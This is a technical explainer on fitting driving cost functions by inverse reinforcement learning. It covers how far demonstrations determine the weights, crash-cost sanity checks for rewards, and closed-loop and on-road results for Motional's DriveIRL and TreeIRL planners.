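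Maximum entropy also had practical problems. A road network has more long routes than short ones, and if the cost per segment gets too close to zero, the number of routes grows with length faster than their probability shrinks, so the sum over routes is infinite and the fit fails. The researchers managed this by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully, and they prove that it never happens with MMP or with RHIP with a finite $H$. Summing over a finite candidate set also avoids it. RHIP with $H = 10$ was the most accurate version and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

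A better plan didn't always come with better probabilities. With maximum entropy, switching from a weighted sum to separate terms raised the share of exact matches from 45.2 to 49.2 per cent, but it also raised the average negative log-likelihood of the driven routes from 4.4 to 26.7, which means the model gave many of them a probability close to zero. Anyone who wants to use the probabilities has to check them separately.

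The taxi study and the Google Maps study both looked at route choice, where nothing reacts to the car. Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied cars driving among other cars, but did not include a margin method in their comparisons. The case for choosing maximum entropy over a margin method in an on-road planner therefore rests on an analogy with route choice.

### Which objective to use

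A sensible first step is to group similar scenes and count how often drivers chose each manoeuvre. If one manoeuvre has a clear majority in nearly every group, a margin loss is the simpler choice because it only needs a planner that can find the lowest-cost plan. It therefore works when the alternatives are too numerous to list and too uneven to sample fairly. It also doesn't require a theory of why the other drivers did something else, as long as they are a minority. The designer can also build safety into the margin, as in the Uber planners.

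If the groups are split, the engineer should look for a missing feature or fit separate weights for different drivers before changing the objective, since either may remove the disagreement. If disagreement remains, maximum entropy is the better choice, especially where no manoeuvre has a majority. It also suits software that needs probabilities, for example to predict whether the car ahead will pull out. However, it assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as their cost increases, and systematic human errors violate this assumption.

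It is possible to keep the safety margin and still average over the alternatives, by putting the task loss inside the sum:

$$w\cdot f(d_i) + \log\sum_\tau e^{L_i(\tau) - w\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

Dangerous candidates then count for more during fitting, so the weights must assign them higher costs. The fitted costs no longer reproduce how often drivers made each choice, which is acceptable in a planner that only picks the lowest-cost trajectory but not in a model that predicts other drivers.

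## Checking how far the demonstrations determine the weights

A planner can reproduce every demonstration even when the demonstrations hardly determine its weights. To separate this problem from human error, assume for now that the driver is optimal, meaning she always chooses the plan with the lowest cost under some fixed weights, and that the features capture everything she cares about. Even then, a wide range of weights usually fits her driving. In this section, $w$ stands for cost weights. The theorems below are about rewards, but they also hold for costs with the sign reversed.

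### The range of answers in the truck scene

In the scene with the slow truck, the driver overtook wide instead of staying behind or cutting in. Let $\rho$ be the weight on closeness divided by the weight on delay. Staying behind would have added 0.5 of delay and saved 0.1 of closeness, so overtaking wide is better if $\rho$ is below 5. Cutting in would have saved 0.2 of delay and added 0.4 of closeness, so overtaking wide is better if $\rho$ is above 0.5.

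The driver's choice is the best one for any ratio of closeness weight to delay weight between 0.5 and 5. At a ratio of 0.5, she would accept two units of closeness to avoid one unit of delay, and at 5 she would accept only a fifth of a unit.

The earlier fit by maximum margin planning (MMP), about $(0.72, 1.61)$ for delay and closeness, has a ratio of 2.2. Doubling the task loss for cutting in from 0.5 to 1.0 changes the weights to $(1.0, 3.0)$, a ratio of 3. With task losses of $L_A$ for staying behind and $L_B$ for cutting in, the fitted ratio is

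$$\rho = \frac{5L_B + 2L_A}{L_B + 4L_A}.$$

This ratio approaches 5 as $L_B/L_A$ grows and 0.5 as $L_B/L_A$ shrinks. The demonstration sets only these two limits, and the designer can obtain any ratio between them by choosing the task losses.

The choice of ratio can change how the car drives. Suppose that in a new scene, overtaking reduces delay by 0.3 and increases closeness by 0.12 compared with waiting, so the two plans tie at a ratio of 2.5. A planner with a ratio of 2.2 would overtake and one with a ratio of 3 would wait, and we can't tell from the recording which the driver would have done.

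*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists max-margin methods among those that select a single reward, and notes that recent research has shifted towards learning the entire set of rewards that explain the behaviour. It also warns that the ambiguity gets worse if the reward may change over time, because it can then arise at every time step. The largest version of the 2019 Uber planner allows this because it has separate weights for each of 21 time steps.

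### Why different weights fit the same driving

The simplest source of ambiguity is scale. Doubling every weight doubles every cost and leaves the order of the plans unchanged. In a max-margin fit, the task loss sets the overall size of the weights, so only the ratios between weights can give information about an optimal driver.

A less obvious source is potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

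$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. In the discounted total, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is the same whatever the driver does next, so the best policy doesn't change.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the potential is 10 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 9 for entering the right lane, −1 for each step spent staying in it and −10 for leaving it. A driver who enters the lane and stays forever gains $9 - (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0$. One who enters, stays for one more step and leaves gains $9 - 0.9 - 8.1 = 0$. An engineer who found these numbers in a fitted reward might conclude that the driver dislikes being in the right lane but likes moving into it, although the numbers are not evidence of either preference.

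Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a shaping term to the reward and multiplying the reward by a positive number both preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may lead to a worse policy. When the environment is fixed, as in recordings from one road, many other changes can leave the driver's choices the same.

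Shaping is guaranteed to leave the planner's choice unchanged only if the planner counts rewards to the end. If it looks only $H$ steps ahead, each plan's total reward also includes the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$, which depends on where the plan ends. In the example, with five steps, any plan that ends in the right lane gains 5.9, which could easily change the choice. A short feature list reduces the problem, because the shaping reward needs features for entering and leaving the lane, and a cost with a single feature for being in the right lane can't express it.

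The demonstrations don't always determine every weight. An optimal driver's choices constrain the weights only through the differences $f(p) - f(d)$ between each alternative $p$ and the demonstration $d$. If a feature has the same value for every plan in each recorded scene, its difference is always zero and its weight can be anything. The penalty on large weights then sets that weight to zero, which is often a bad guess. Ratliff and colleagues suggest the option of penalising the distance from the engineer's prior estimate of the weights instead of the distance from zero. The unconstrained weight then keeps the engineer's value, although this is still a guess.

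Two features that always change together cause a similar problem, because the data determine only their combined effect. If they are identical in every recording, the solution with the smallest weights splits that effect equally between them.

If an event never occurs in the demonstrations, they usually limit its weight on one side only. Suppose a driver accepts 0.3 of extra delay to avoid a plan that ends in a collision, and the weight on delay is 1. Her choice implies that the collision weight is at least 0.3, but a thousand or a million would fit equally well. If the task loss for the collision is 5 and no other scene requires a higher weight, a max-margin fit returns 5.3, the lowest value that meets the margin. The fit penalizes large weights, so it pushes the collision weight towards the low, dangerous end of its range.

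To get an upper limit on the collision weight, the engineer needs scenes where the driver accepts some risk. If she passes a parked van at a speed that saves 0.2 of delay and adds a one-in-a-million chance of collision, the weight can be at most 200,000. This requires a feature for the probability of a collision, estimated accurately even when the risk is very small.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

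According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity about the reward is harmless for an application if every reward that fits the data produces the same result in that application. For example, an engineer building a planner for one road doesn't need the true ratio of the closeness weight to the delay weight if every ratio that fits the demonstrations leads to the same driving on that road.

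They prove that this holds when the data show all the optimal actions in every state and the car uses the reward in the same environment, with the same discount factor and the same dynamics (how actions change the state, such as how quickly braking slows the car). Requiring the data to show all the optimal actions excludes the zero reward, because a zero reward would make every action optimal and the driver would have to take all of them.

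Recordings show only the states that the driver entered. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in other states can vary greatly, as long as it doesn't make leaving the recorded states attractive. If an optimal driver never drifts onto the verge, her recordings don't determine how the car should get back from it. This ambiguity can matter even on the same road if a steering error puts the car on the verge.

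Ambiguity also matters when the dynamics change, as with the earlier pair of costs, one based on a fixed gap of 50 metres and the other on the braking distance. On a dry road at 25 metres a second, a car that brakes at 6.25 metres per second squared has a braking distance of $25^2/(2 \times 6.25) = 50$ metres, ignoring reaction time. If both costs penalise each metre of shortfall in the gap with equal weights, they assign the same cost to every plan recorded under those conditions.

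On ice, the car can brake at only 1.25 metres per second squared, which gives a braking distance of 250 metres. If the car is 60 metres behind a lorry at the same speed, the first cost gives no penalty. Under the second, the gap is 190 metres too short, so the planner drops back. If the engineer includes both features, the max-margin fit gives each of them half the weight, and the planner will sacrifice only half as much time as it should to restore its braking distance.

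### What a second environment reveals

The best-known results on how much behaviour determines the reward assume that the driver maximises her reward plus an entropy bonus, which makes her choices partly random. As in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, we can then infer from the probabilities of her actions how much better one action is than another.

For such a driver, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the transition probabilities, and let $\lambda$ be the known size of the entropy bonus. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

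$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and $v$ is then the value of each state. No other rewards do. With 1,000 states and five actions, the reward has 5,000 entries and the policy determines only 4,000 of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 1,000 are the values in $v$, which can be anything. The terms with $v$ are a form of shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

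Cao and colleagues explain that an action reveals its immediate reward and the value of where it leads only as a sum. A second environment can separate the two. They consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, and write $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde P$ for those of the second. The theorem requires that the equations

$$u(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s') = \tilde u(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde u(s') \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

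hold only if at least one of the functions $u$ and $\tilde u$ is constant. If so, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that some reward fits both.

In the right-lane example, the shaping term adds nothing to any policy's total when the discount factor is 0.9. For a driver with a discount factor of 0.5, it adds $9 - (0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 8$ to the total for entering the right lane and staying in it. If she is no more inclined to enter the lane than the unshaped reward predicts, the engineer can reject the shaped reward.

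Cao and colleagues also prove a result for a single driver with a fixed number of steps left, such as one approaching her exit. Her policy changes as the exit gets closer, which supplies some of the same information. The result requires the reward to stay the same at every step, and the engineer must know the value of each final state and the policy at every remaining time. All states must also be reachable after the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions must lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state.

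The condition on $u$ and $\tilde u$ is hard to verify directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, and let $|S|$ be the number of states. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

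$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1,$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. The rank is the number of independent equations that the two policies supply for the $2|S|$ unknown state values. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes no choices. (This is true for a planner that always counts the same number of steps. If a planner stops counting when it reaches its goal, an added cost per step makes it prefer shorter routes.)

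Small errors in estimated tables can make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's second-smallest singular value to measure how far it is from having a lower rank. When each table is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, this value must exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor to guarantee the result. With five actions ($k = 5$) and a discount factor of 0.99, a singular value of 0.05 is large enough only if the tables are accurate to about 0.016.

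The weights are easier to determine when the reward depends on a limited list of features. In a simulated investment problem with 400 states, the rank for two experts was 552, below the 799 that the theorem requires. When Rolland and colleagues used the fact that the true reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the corresponding matrix had the full rank of 803, and the two experts determined the weights exactly. The same approach would suit a driving cost with a few well-chosen features. But if the list omits something that matters to the driver, the matrix can still have full rank even though the unique solution is wrong.

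Demonstrations from any number of experts can't fully determine the weights if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the driver and the rest of the state. A driver might lose 5 units of reward for every minute of rain, but she can't stop the rain, so her driving doesn't reveal the loss. A planner can't stop the rain either, so not knowing this loss is harmless. The extra penalty for driving fast in the rain does affect her choices, so recordings can reveal it.

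Rolland and colleagues also state that a reward is safe to use in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow the set of fitting rewards any further. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent around, they never recovered the full reward. But after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under new wind patterns.

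For driving, the two environments might be a dry road and a wet one, or an empty van and a loaded one. The theorems assume that the reward is the same in both and that the engineer knows the discount factors. Recordings of one driver in both conditions therefore suit the theorems better than recordings of two drivers, whose rewards may well differ. A driver who always picks the best plan also reveals less about the reward than the theorems assume. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work by Amin and Singh covers this case, which has no entropy bonus. Demonstrations in suitably chosen environments can then determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant.

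### What other data leave open

An engineer can also ask people to compare stretches of driving. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined in a single environment, even with unlimited data:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Trajectories of an optimal driver | The same, and most of the reward in states she never enters |
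| The policy of a driver whose mistakes become exponentially rarer as they get worse | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Comparisons of stretches of driving, without errors | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
| The same comparisons, with errors that become exponentially rarer as the difference grows | Only the reward for transitions that can't happen |

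Comparisons reveal more when people sometimes make errors. If a passenger always prefers one clip to another, the engineer learns only which is better. If the passenger prefers it 80 per cent of the time, the engineer can use the assumed error model to calculate how much better it is. This calculation depends heavily on the model being exactly right. The last row also assumes that people can compare stretches of any length, down to a single step, which would be hard with real driving clips.

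Shifting reward between outcomes, as in the third row, can prevent the reward from transferring to new conditions. Suppose braking on a dry road stops the car 99 times in 100 and makes it slide once. Adding 1 to the reward for braking and stopping, and subtracting 99 from the reward for braking and sliding, leaves the average reward for braking unchanged, so it doesn't affect the driver's choices. On ice, where half the attempts end in a slide, the same change lowers the average reward for braking by 49.

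Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, rewards that fit the first can imply any average reward in the second. The theorem requires a reward that can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. A weighted sum of a few features is much more constrained, because a single weight on sliding applies to every action that can end in a slide.

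### Choosing where to record next

Demonstrations from one environment can't determine the reward, so recent work on moving rewards to new conditions adds either an assumption or more data. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) adds an assumption. Before using the reward, it fixes the reward's average in each state under a chosen policy, which leaves only one reward that fits. Its opening example is a car that must drive on city streets but whose demonstrations come from a closed test track.

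We can't tell from the test-track demonstrations whether that choice is right. One common choice is to set the reward of a reference action to zero in every state. If that action were holding speed, its immediate reward would be the same on an empty road as beside a cyclist. The rewards for the other actions compensate for this on the test track, but they may not in a city, where the same actions lead to different outcomes.

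Given the normalisation, Hao and colleagues study how errors in the estimated reward affect the new policy. Fitting the reward first and then planning with it passes those errors directly to the policy. Doing both together removes the errors' first-order effect, the part proportional to their size. They confirmed the advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment, not in driving.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) instead collect more demonstrations and choose which environments to collect them in. Their learner selects one environment at a time from a fixed set, and the expert gives a demonstration there. They suggest the method could be used with a driving simulator that has adjustable road conditions, because the road is easy to change but an expert's time is expensive.

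The learner first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. For each environment, it then calculates how much the best policy would change if the weights moved in each direction. Its next choice is the environment that reveals most about the directions it knows least about. After $n$ rounds with $m$ trajectories each, the shortfall in a new environment is at most about

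$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right) + O\big(g_\perp B^2\big).$$

The first term shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. In it, $d_U$ is the number of independent weight directions that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar number that allows for noise in the demonstrations. In the second term, $B$ is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, and $g_\perp$ measures how strongly the best policy in the new environment depends on directions that the available environments don't reveal. More demonstrations never reduce the second term, so in the ice example, a simulator that offers only dry roads at one speed leaves some error however many trajectories are recorded.

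The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert is optimal with a known amount of randomness. Villin and colleagues tested the method on small random problems with 20 states, ten available environments and 100 demonstrations. They measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen:

| Where the demonstrations came from | Environments equally different from one another | Unevenly different |
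|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| All ten in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Chosen actively from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When the environments were equally different, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one, and actively choosing among them added little. Active choice helped much more when some environments were nearly redundant and others were unusual. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. These results come from a version that skips the initial round through all the environments, although the guarantee requires that round. With the round included, the method took about 60 demonstrations to catch up in the mazes.

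The learner often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the places it could reach were equally good. A road scene where the driver's choices don't seem to matter could be useful for the same reason.

Another approach is to assign a probability to every possible reward instead of choosing one. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) do this with a neural network, use the remaining uncertainty to choose the starting state of the next demonstration, and include a simulated highway in their tests. The probabilities don't remove the ambiguity. If the engineer begins by treating every ratio between 0.1 and 10 in the truck scene as equally likely, an optimal driver's choice rules out those below 0.5 and above 5. The remaining ratios are still equally likely, so any preference among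 them has to come from the engineer.

### Narrowing the range

For a driving cost with a few features, the engineer can measure the ambiguity with linear programming. The first step is to list the differences $f(p) - f(d)$ for every alternative in every scene as rows of a matrix and compute its rank. With $k$ features, a rank below $k$ means that at least one combination of weights can change without affecting any comparison. Very small singular values mean that some combination can change with little effect on the comparisons.

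The second step is to find the range of each weight. Because only ratios matter, fix one weight that is known to be positive, such as delay, at 1. Then find the smallest and largest value of each other weight for which every demonstration costs no more than its alternatives:

$$\min \text{ or } \max\; w_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\big(f(p) - f(d_i)\big) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every alternative } p \text{ in every scene } i.$$

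The task loss doesn't appear here, so the designer's opinion of the alternatives doesn't affect the answer. In the truck scene, the two programs return 0.5 and 5 for the closeness weight. For other weights, such as the one on collisions, the second program may return no upper limit.

If no weights satisfy all the constraints, either the driver was not optimal or the features leave out something that mattered to the driver. The engineer has to resolve this before interpreting the ranges.

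The third step is to record a scene where two plans tie at a ratio inside the range, so that either choice rules out part of it. More recordings of the same truck scene would leave the range at 0.5 to 5. A scene where pulling out saves 0.6 of delay and adds 0.1 of closeness wouldn't narrow it either, because the plans tie at a ratio of 6 and she would pull out at every ratio in the range.

The geometric middle of the range is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 5} \approx 1.6$. Suppose that in a second scene pulling out saves 0.32 of delay and adds 0.2 of closeness, so the plans tie at a ratio of 1.6. If the driver waits, the ratio must be at least 1.6. The middle of the new range is about 2.8, so in a third scene pulling out saves 0.28 of delay and adds 0.1 of closeness. If she pulls out, the ratio is at most 2.8.

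The table also shows the ratio that MMP would return at each stage, with a task loss of 0.2 for the wrong choice in each new scene:

| Scenes recorded | Ratios that fit | MMP ratio, task loss of 0.5 for cutting in | MMP ratio, task loss of 1.0 for cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck scene | 0.5 to 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| With the second scene | 1.6 to 5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| With the third scene | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

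Two well-chosen recordings reduce the range from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.75. Doubling the task loss for cutting in no longer has an effect, because the new scenes set tighter limits. The task losses in those scenes can still move the fitted ratio, but only between 1.6 and 2.8.

In a simulator, the engineer can build such scenes. With existing recordings, she can search for moments when two plans tie, meaning they have equal costs, at a weight ratio inside the current range. A small measurement error could put the tie on the wrong side of the driver's true ratio, so several recordings near each tie are safer than one. If an optimal driver sometimes picks one plan and sometimes the other in exactly the same scene, the two must have equal costs, which determines the ratio exactly. This is why the expert in the three-policy example, who mixed two styles, was optimal under only one ratio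 of weights.

How far to narrow the range depends on where the car will drive. For each new scene, another linear program can check whether any weights that fit the data give a candidate trajectory the lowest cost. If only one candidate passes, the remaining ambiguity in the weights doesn't affect what the car does there. After the three recordings, every ratio that fits makes the car pull out in a scene where the plans tie at a ratio of 4. In the earlier scene with a tie at 2.5, some ratios that fit make the car pull out and others don't. A recording of that scene would show which plan the driver prefers.

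## Testing whether the cost produces safe driving

A planner can still hit the car in front even if its cost function fits the recordings closely and the recordings determine the weights well. Engineers usually measure the fit with an open-loop test, which compares each plan with what the human did next and moves on to the next recorded moment. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator or on a road and has to continue from wherever its last plan took the car.

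### Errors that the recording hides

Suppose a fitted cost puts slightly too little weight on the gap ahead, so the planner closes in on the car in front at 0.3 metres a second while the human held a steady gap. After three seconds, the plan is 0.9 metres from the human's position, which is closer than the 2019 Uber planner came in its open-loop tests. An open-loop test then starts the next plan from the human's position, so the error resets to zero. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and the car has lost 18 metres of gap after a minute.

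A good cost would prevent this, because the penalty for closeness would grow as the gap shrank. But recordings hardly determine the cost of states that a careful driver avoids, such as drifting onto the verge or following at a gap that is already too short. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in planners that copy human actions, where small deviations accumulate until the car is in situations unlike any in the training data. A planner that chooses from a candidate set is partly protected if every candidate leads back to the lane.

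DriveIRL, the planner trained on 500 hours of driving, has this protection. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested it by removing one feature at a time and letting each version drive ten-second scenes in a simulator, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Their results show how loosely closeness to the human is related to safety:

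| Version | Distance from human | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six features | 2.290 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.925 |
| Without time to collision | 2.679 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.865 |
| Without maximum jerk | 2.201 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.863 |
| Without the car's own past motion | 2.905 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.901 |

The version without past motion strayed furthest from the human demonstrations, but the version without time to collision collided eleven times as often. The version without the jerk feature stayed closer to the demonstrations than the full model did, but tailgated nearly twice as much.

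Replaying recorded traffic also distorts the results, because the other cars don't react. If the planner drives more slowly than the human did, the recorded car behind may run into it, so Phan-Minh and colleagues treat their safety score as a lower bound. Replay can also make a planner look safer than it is, because a recorded car that gave way to the human will give way to the planner too, even if a real driver would have kept going in response to what the planner did.

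The cost assigned to a crash needs a separate check because, in the planners described so far, it came from the margin, the candidate set or a number set by hand rather than from the recordings.

### How many crashes the cost would allow

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose a check that needs only the cost function and some arithmetic. It compares three trips. In one the car arrives, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. If the crash costs less than staying parked, the cost function has already failed. Otherwise, there is a probability $p$ of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same average cost:

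$$C_{\text{parked}} = p\,C_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{crash}}.$$

Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash at which driving is just worthwhile:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C_{\text{crash}} - C_{\text{parked}}}{C_{\text{parked}} - C_{\text{arrive}}}.$$

The engineer can convert this to kilometres per crash by adding the half trip before the crash and multiplying by the length of a trip, then compare the result with that of human drivers.

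One published reward for crossing a junction gives −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that the crossing is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a car which doesn't move runs into the 20-second time limit. The total rewards are then:

- Arriving: $-0.01 \times 20 + 1 = 0.8$
- Crashing halfway: $-0.01 \times 10 - 10 = -10.1$
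- Not moving: $-0.01 \times 100 = -1$

The ratio is $(-1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1) = 5.06$ completed crossings per crash, or one crash every $5.56 \times 0.02 = 0.11$ kilometres. A planner that maximises this reward would drive rather than wait, even if it crashed on one crossing in six. At junctions with a blocked view, the same task has a 60-second time limit, which lowers the reward for waiting. With the other assumptions unchanged, one crash every 47 metres would then be acceptable.

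Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten rewards in detail. For nine of them, they could calculate whether crashing halfway through a trip scored higher than staying parked. It did in seven, including one for a racing video game. The other two scored driving above staying parked unless the car crashed more often than once every 0.11 and 1.02 kilometres, respectively. Even the lower of these crash rates is 2,000 times that of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

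This comparison implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would drive about 75,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes. To match even the drunk teenager, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. A junction is more dangerous per kilometre than an average road, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how far the penalty falls short, but this can't explain a gap of four orders of magnitude.

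People wrote these rewards by hand, but Knox and colleagues recommend applying most of their checks to learned rewards too. They see no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and they consider trusting one blindly unacceptable where safety is at stake.

For weights fitted to clips of a few seconds, it is easier to compare crashes with saved time directly. If a crash adds $K$ to the cost and each second of delay adds $c$, a riskier style that saves $s$ seconds per kilometre is worth one crash every

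$$\frac{K}{c\,s}\ \text{kilometres}.$$

In an earlier example, a max-margin fit gave collisions a weight of 5.3 and delay a weight of 1. If one unit of delay is ten seconds, a crash is equivalent to a 53-second delay. Riskier driving that saves five seconds per kilometre would then break even at one crash every 10.6 kilometres. To raise that distance to the sober teenager's 75,000 kilometres between crashes, the collision weight would have to be 37,500.

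The engineer should calculate $K$ from complete trajectories, because closeness and hard braking before the impact also add to the cost. She should also compare near misses with safe passes. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) criticise rewards that treat safety only as a collision penalty, because they ignore the risk of the actions that lead to a collision. If passing a cyclist at 30 centimetres has no higher cost than passing at 1.5 metres, raising the collision weight won't fix the problem.

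If the fitted penalty for a crash is too low, the engineer has to set a higher one by hand. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the cost in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, preventing one death is worth 580,000 hours of delay.

Another of their checks is useful when a planner misbehaves in a closed-loop test. The engineer edits the trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then computes the cost of both versions. If the original has the lower cost, the cost function favours the bad behaviour. If the edited version has the lower cost, the planner failed to find or choose it, and refitting the weights is unlikely to help.

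### Learned scorers on the roads of Las Vegas

The self-driving company Motional tested its DriveIRL system and the successor, TreeIRL, on public roads. Both learn to score candidate trajectories with maximum entropy instead of margins, so the tests show how a learned cost performs in traffic, but not whether a margin loss would have produced a better or worse cost.

DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories by combining paths back to the lane with constant accelerations, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. An optional safety filter removes candidates that could leave the car without a safe way to continue. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes from the training data, so the network mainly learned to follow other cars.

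TreeIRL keeps DriveIRL's design but replaces the fixed procedure for generating candidate trajectories with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds trajectories from half-second steps, choosing one of five jerk values at each step, and spends more time on sequences that have scored well so far. After 400 rounds, it passes 100 eight-second trajectories to the learned scorer. The search controls only the car's speed along the lane.

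Tomov and colleagues trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving. In each scene, it learned to pick the candidate closest to the human's trajectory, excluding any that would have hit another road user. The search has its own cost, with weights set by hand. Each step adds 0.1 for every metre per second below the speed limit, and a collision adds 10 times the square of the speed difference.

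These hand-set weights fail the crash check. On a road with a limit of 15 metres a second, standing still for eight seconds costs 24, while driving at the limit for the same time costs −3.2 because it earns a small bonus. Hitting the car ahead at 10 metres a second above its speed costs 1,000 for each half-second of overlap. If each crash has one half-second of overlap, driving with a crash about every 4 kilometres costs roughly the same as standing still for the same time.

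The search can still avoid such crashes because it treats its traffic forecast as certain. A predicted crash of this kind adds at least 1,000 to the cost, while driving instead of standing still lowers the cost by at most about 27. The low penalty would matter if the search had to weigh a small chance of a crash against a little saved time.

Tomov and colleagues compared the planners in two simulators and over 536 miles of road driving with a safety driver on board. The first column shows the search without the learned scorer. The takeover counts follow from the reported miles and rates:

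| Test | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with safety filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per scenario, 7,051 simulated scenarios | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distance from human in those scenarios | 3.82 m | 3.53 m | 3.56 m | 3.75 m |
| Collisions per scenario, 134 difficult cut-ins | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Front collisions per scenario, 717 detailed simulations | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
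| Road miles | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | more than 115.8 | 5.85 | 2.84 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of jerky driving | 2.83 | 6.43 | 2.20 | 13.42 |

In the large simulated test, the four planners had the same collision rate to two decimal places. DriveIRL stayed closest to the human in the simulator but needed the most safety takeovers on the road. TreeIRL went 12.5 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL.

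The learned scorer made driving safer as well as smoother. Compared with the search alone, TreeIRL had about 40 per cent fewer collisions in difficult cut-ins and went more than twice as far between takeovers, and jerky driving was almost five times rarer. But better candidate trajectories seem to have mattered more than the scorer. DriveIRL and TreeIRL use the same kind of scorer, but Tomov and colleagues report that most of DriveIRL's candidates, and sometimes all of them, braked or accelerated too much for the scene. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the candidates, because TreeIRL's training also put more weight on speed and on the first few seconds of each trajectory.

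Counting all safety takeovers, TreeIRL improved on DriveIRL by a factor of 12.5. Tomov and colleagues describe the improvement in safety as close to two orders of magnitude, which is true of takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead. DriveIRL needed about 25 of those in 64 miles, and TreeIRL needed none in 268. Four of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers were for traffic lights and none were for cut-ins or the car ahead, so the other 11 fall outside the paper's named categories.

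Safety drivers step in when the car seems unsafe, and when Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in a simulator, many would not have ended in a collision. They reasonably argue that takeovers reflect how safe passengers feel, but this also makes takeover rates hard to compare with human crash rates.

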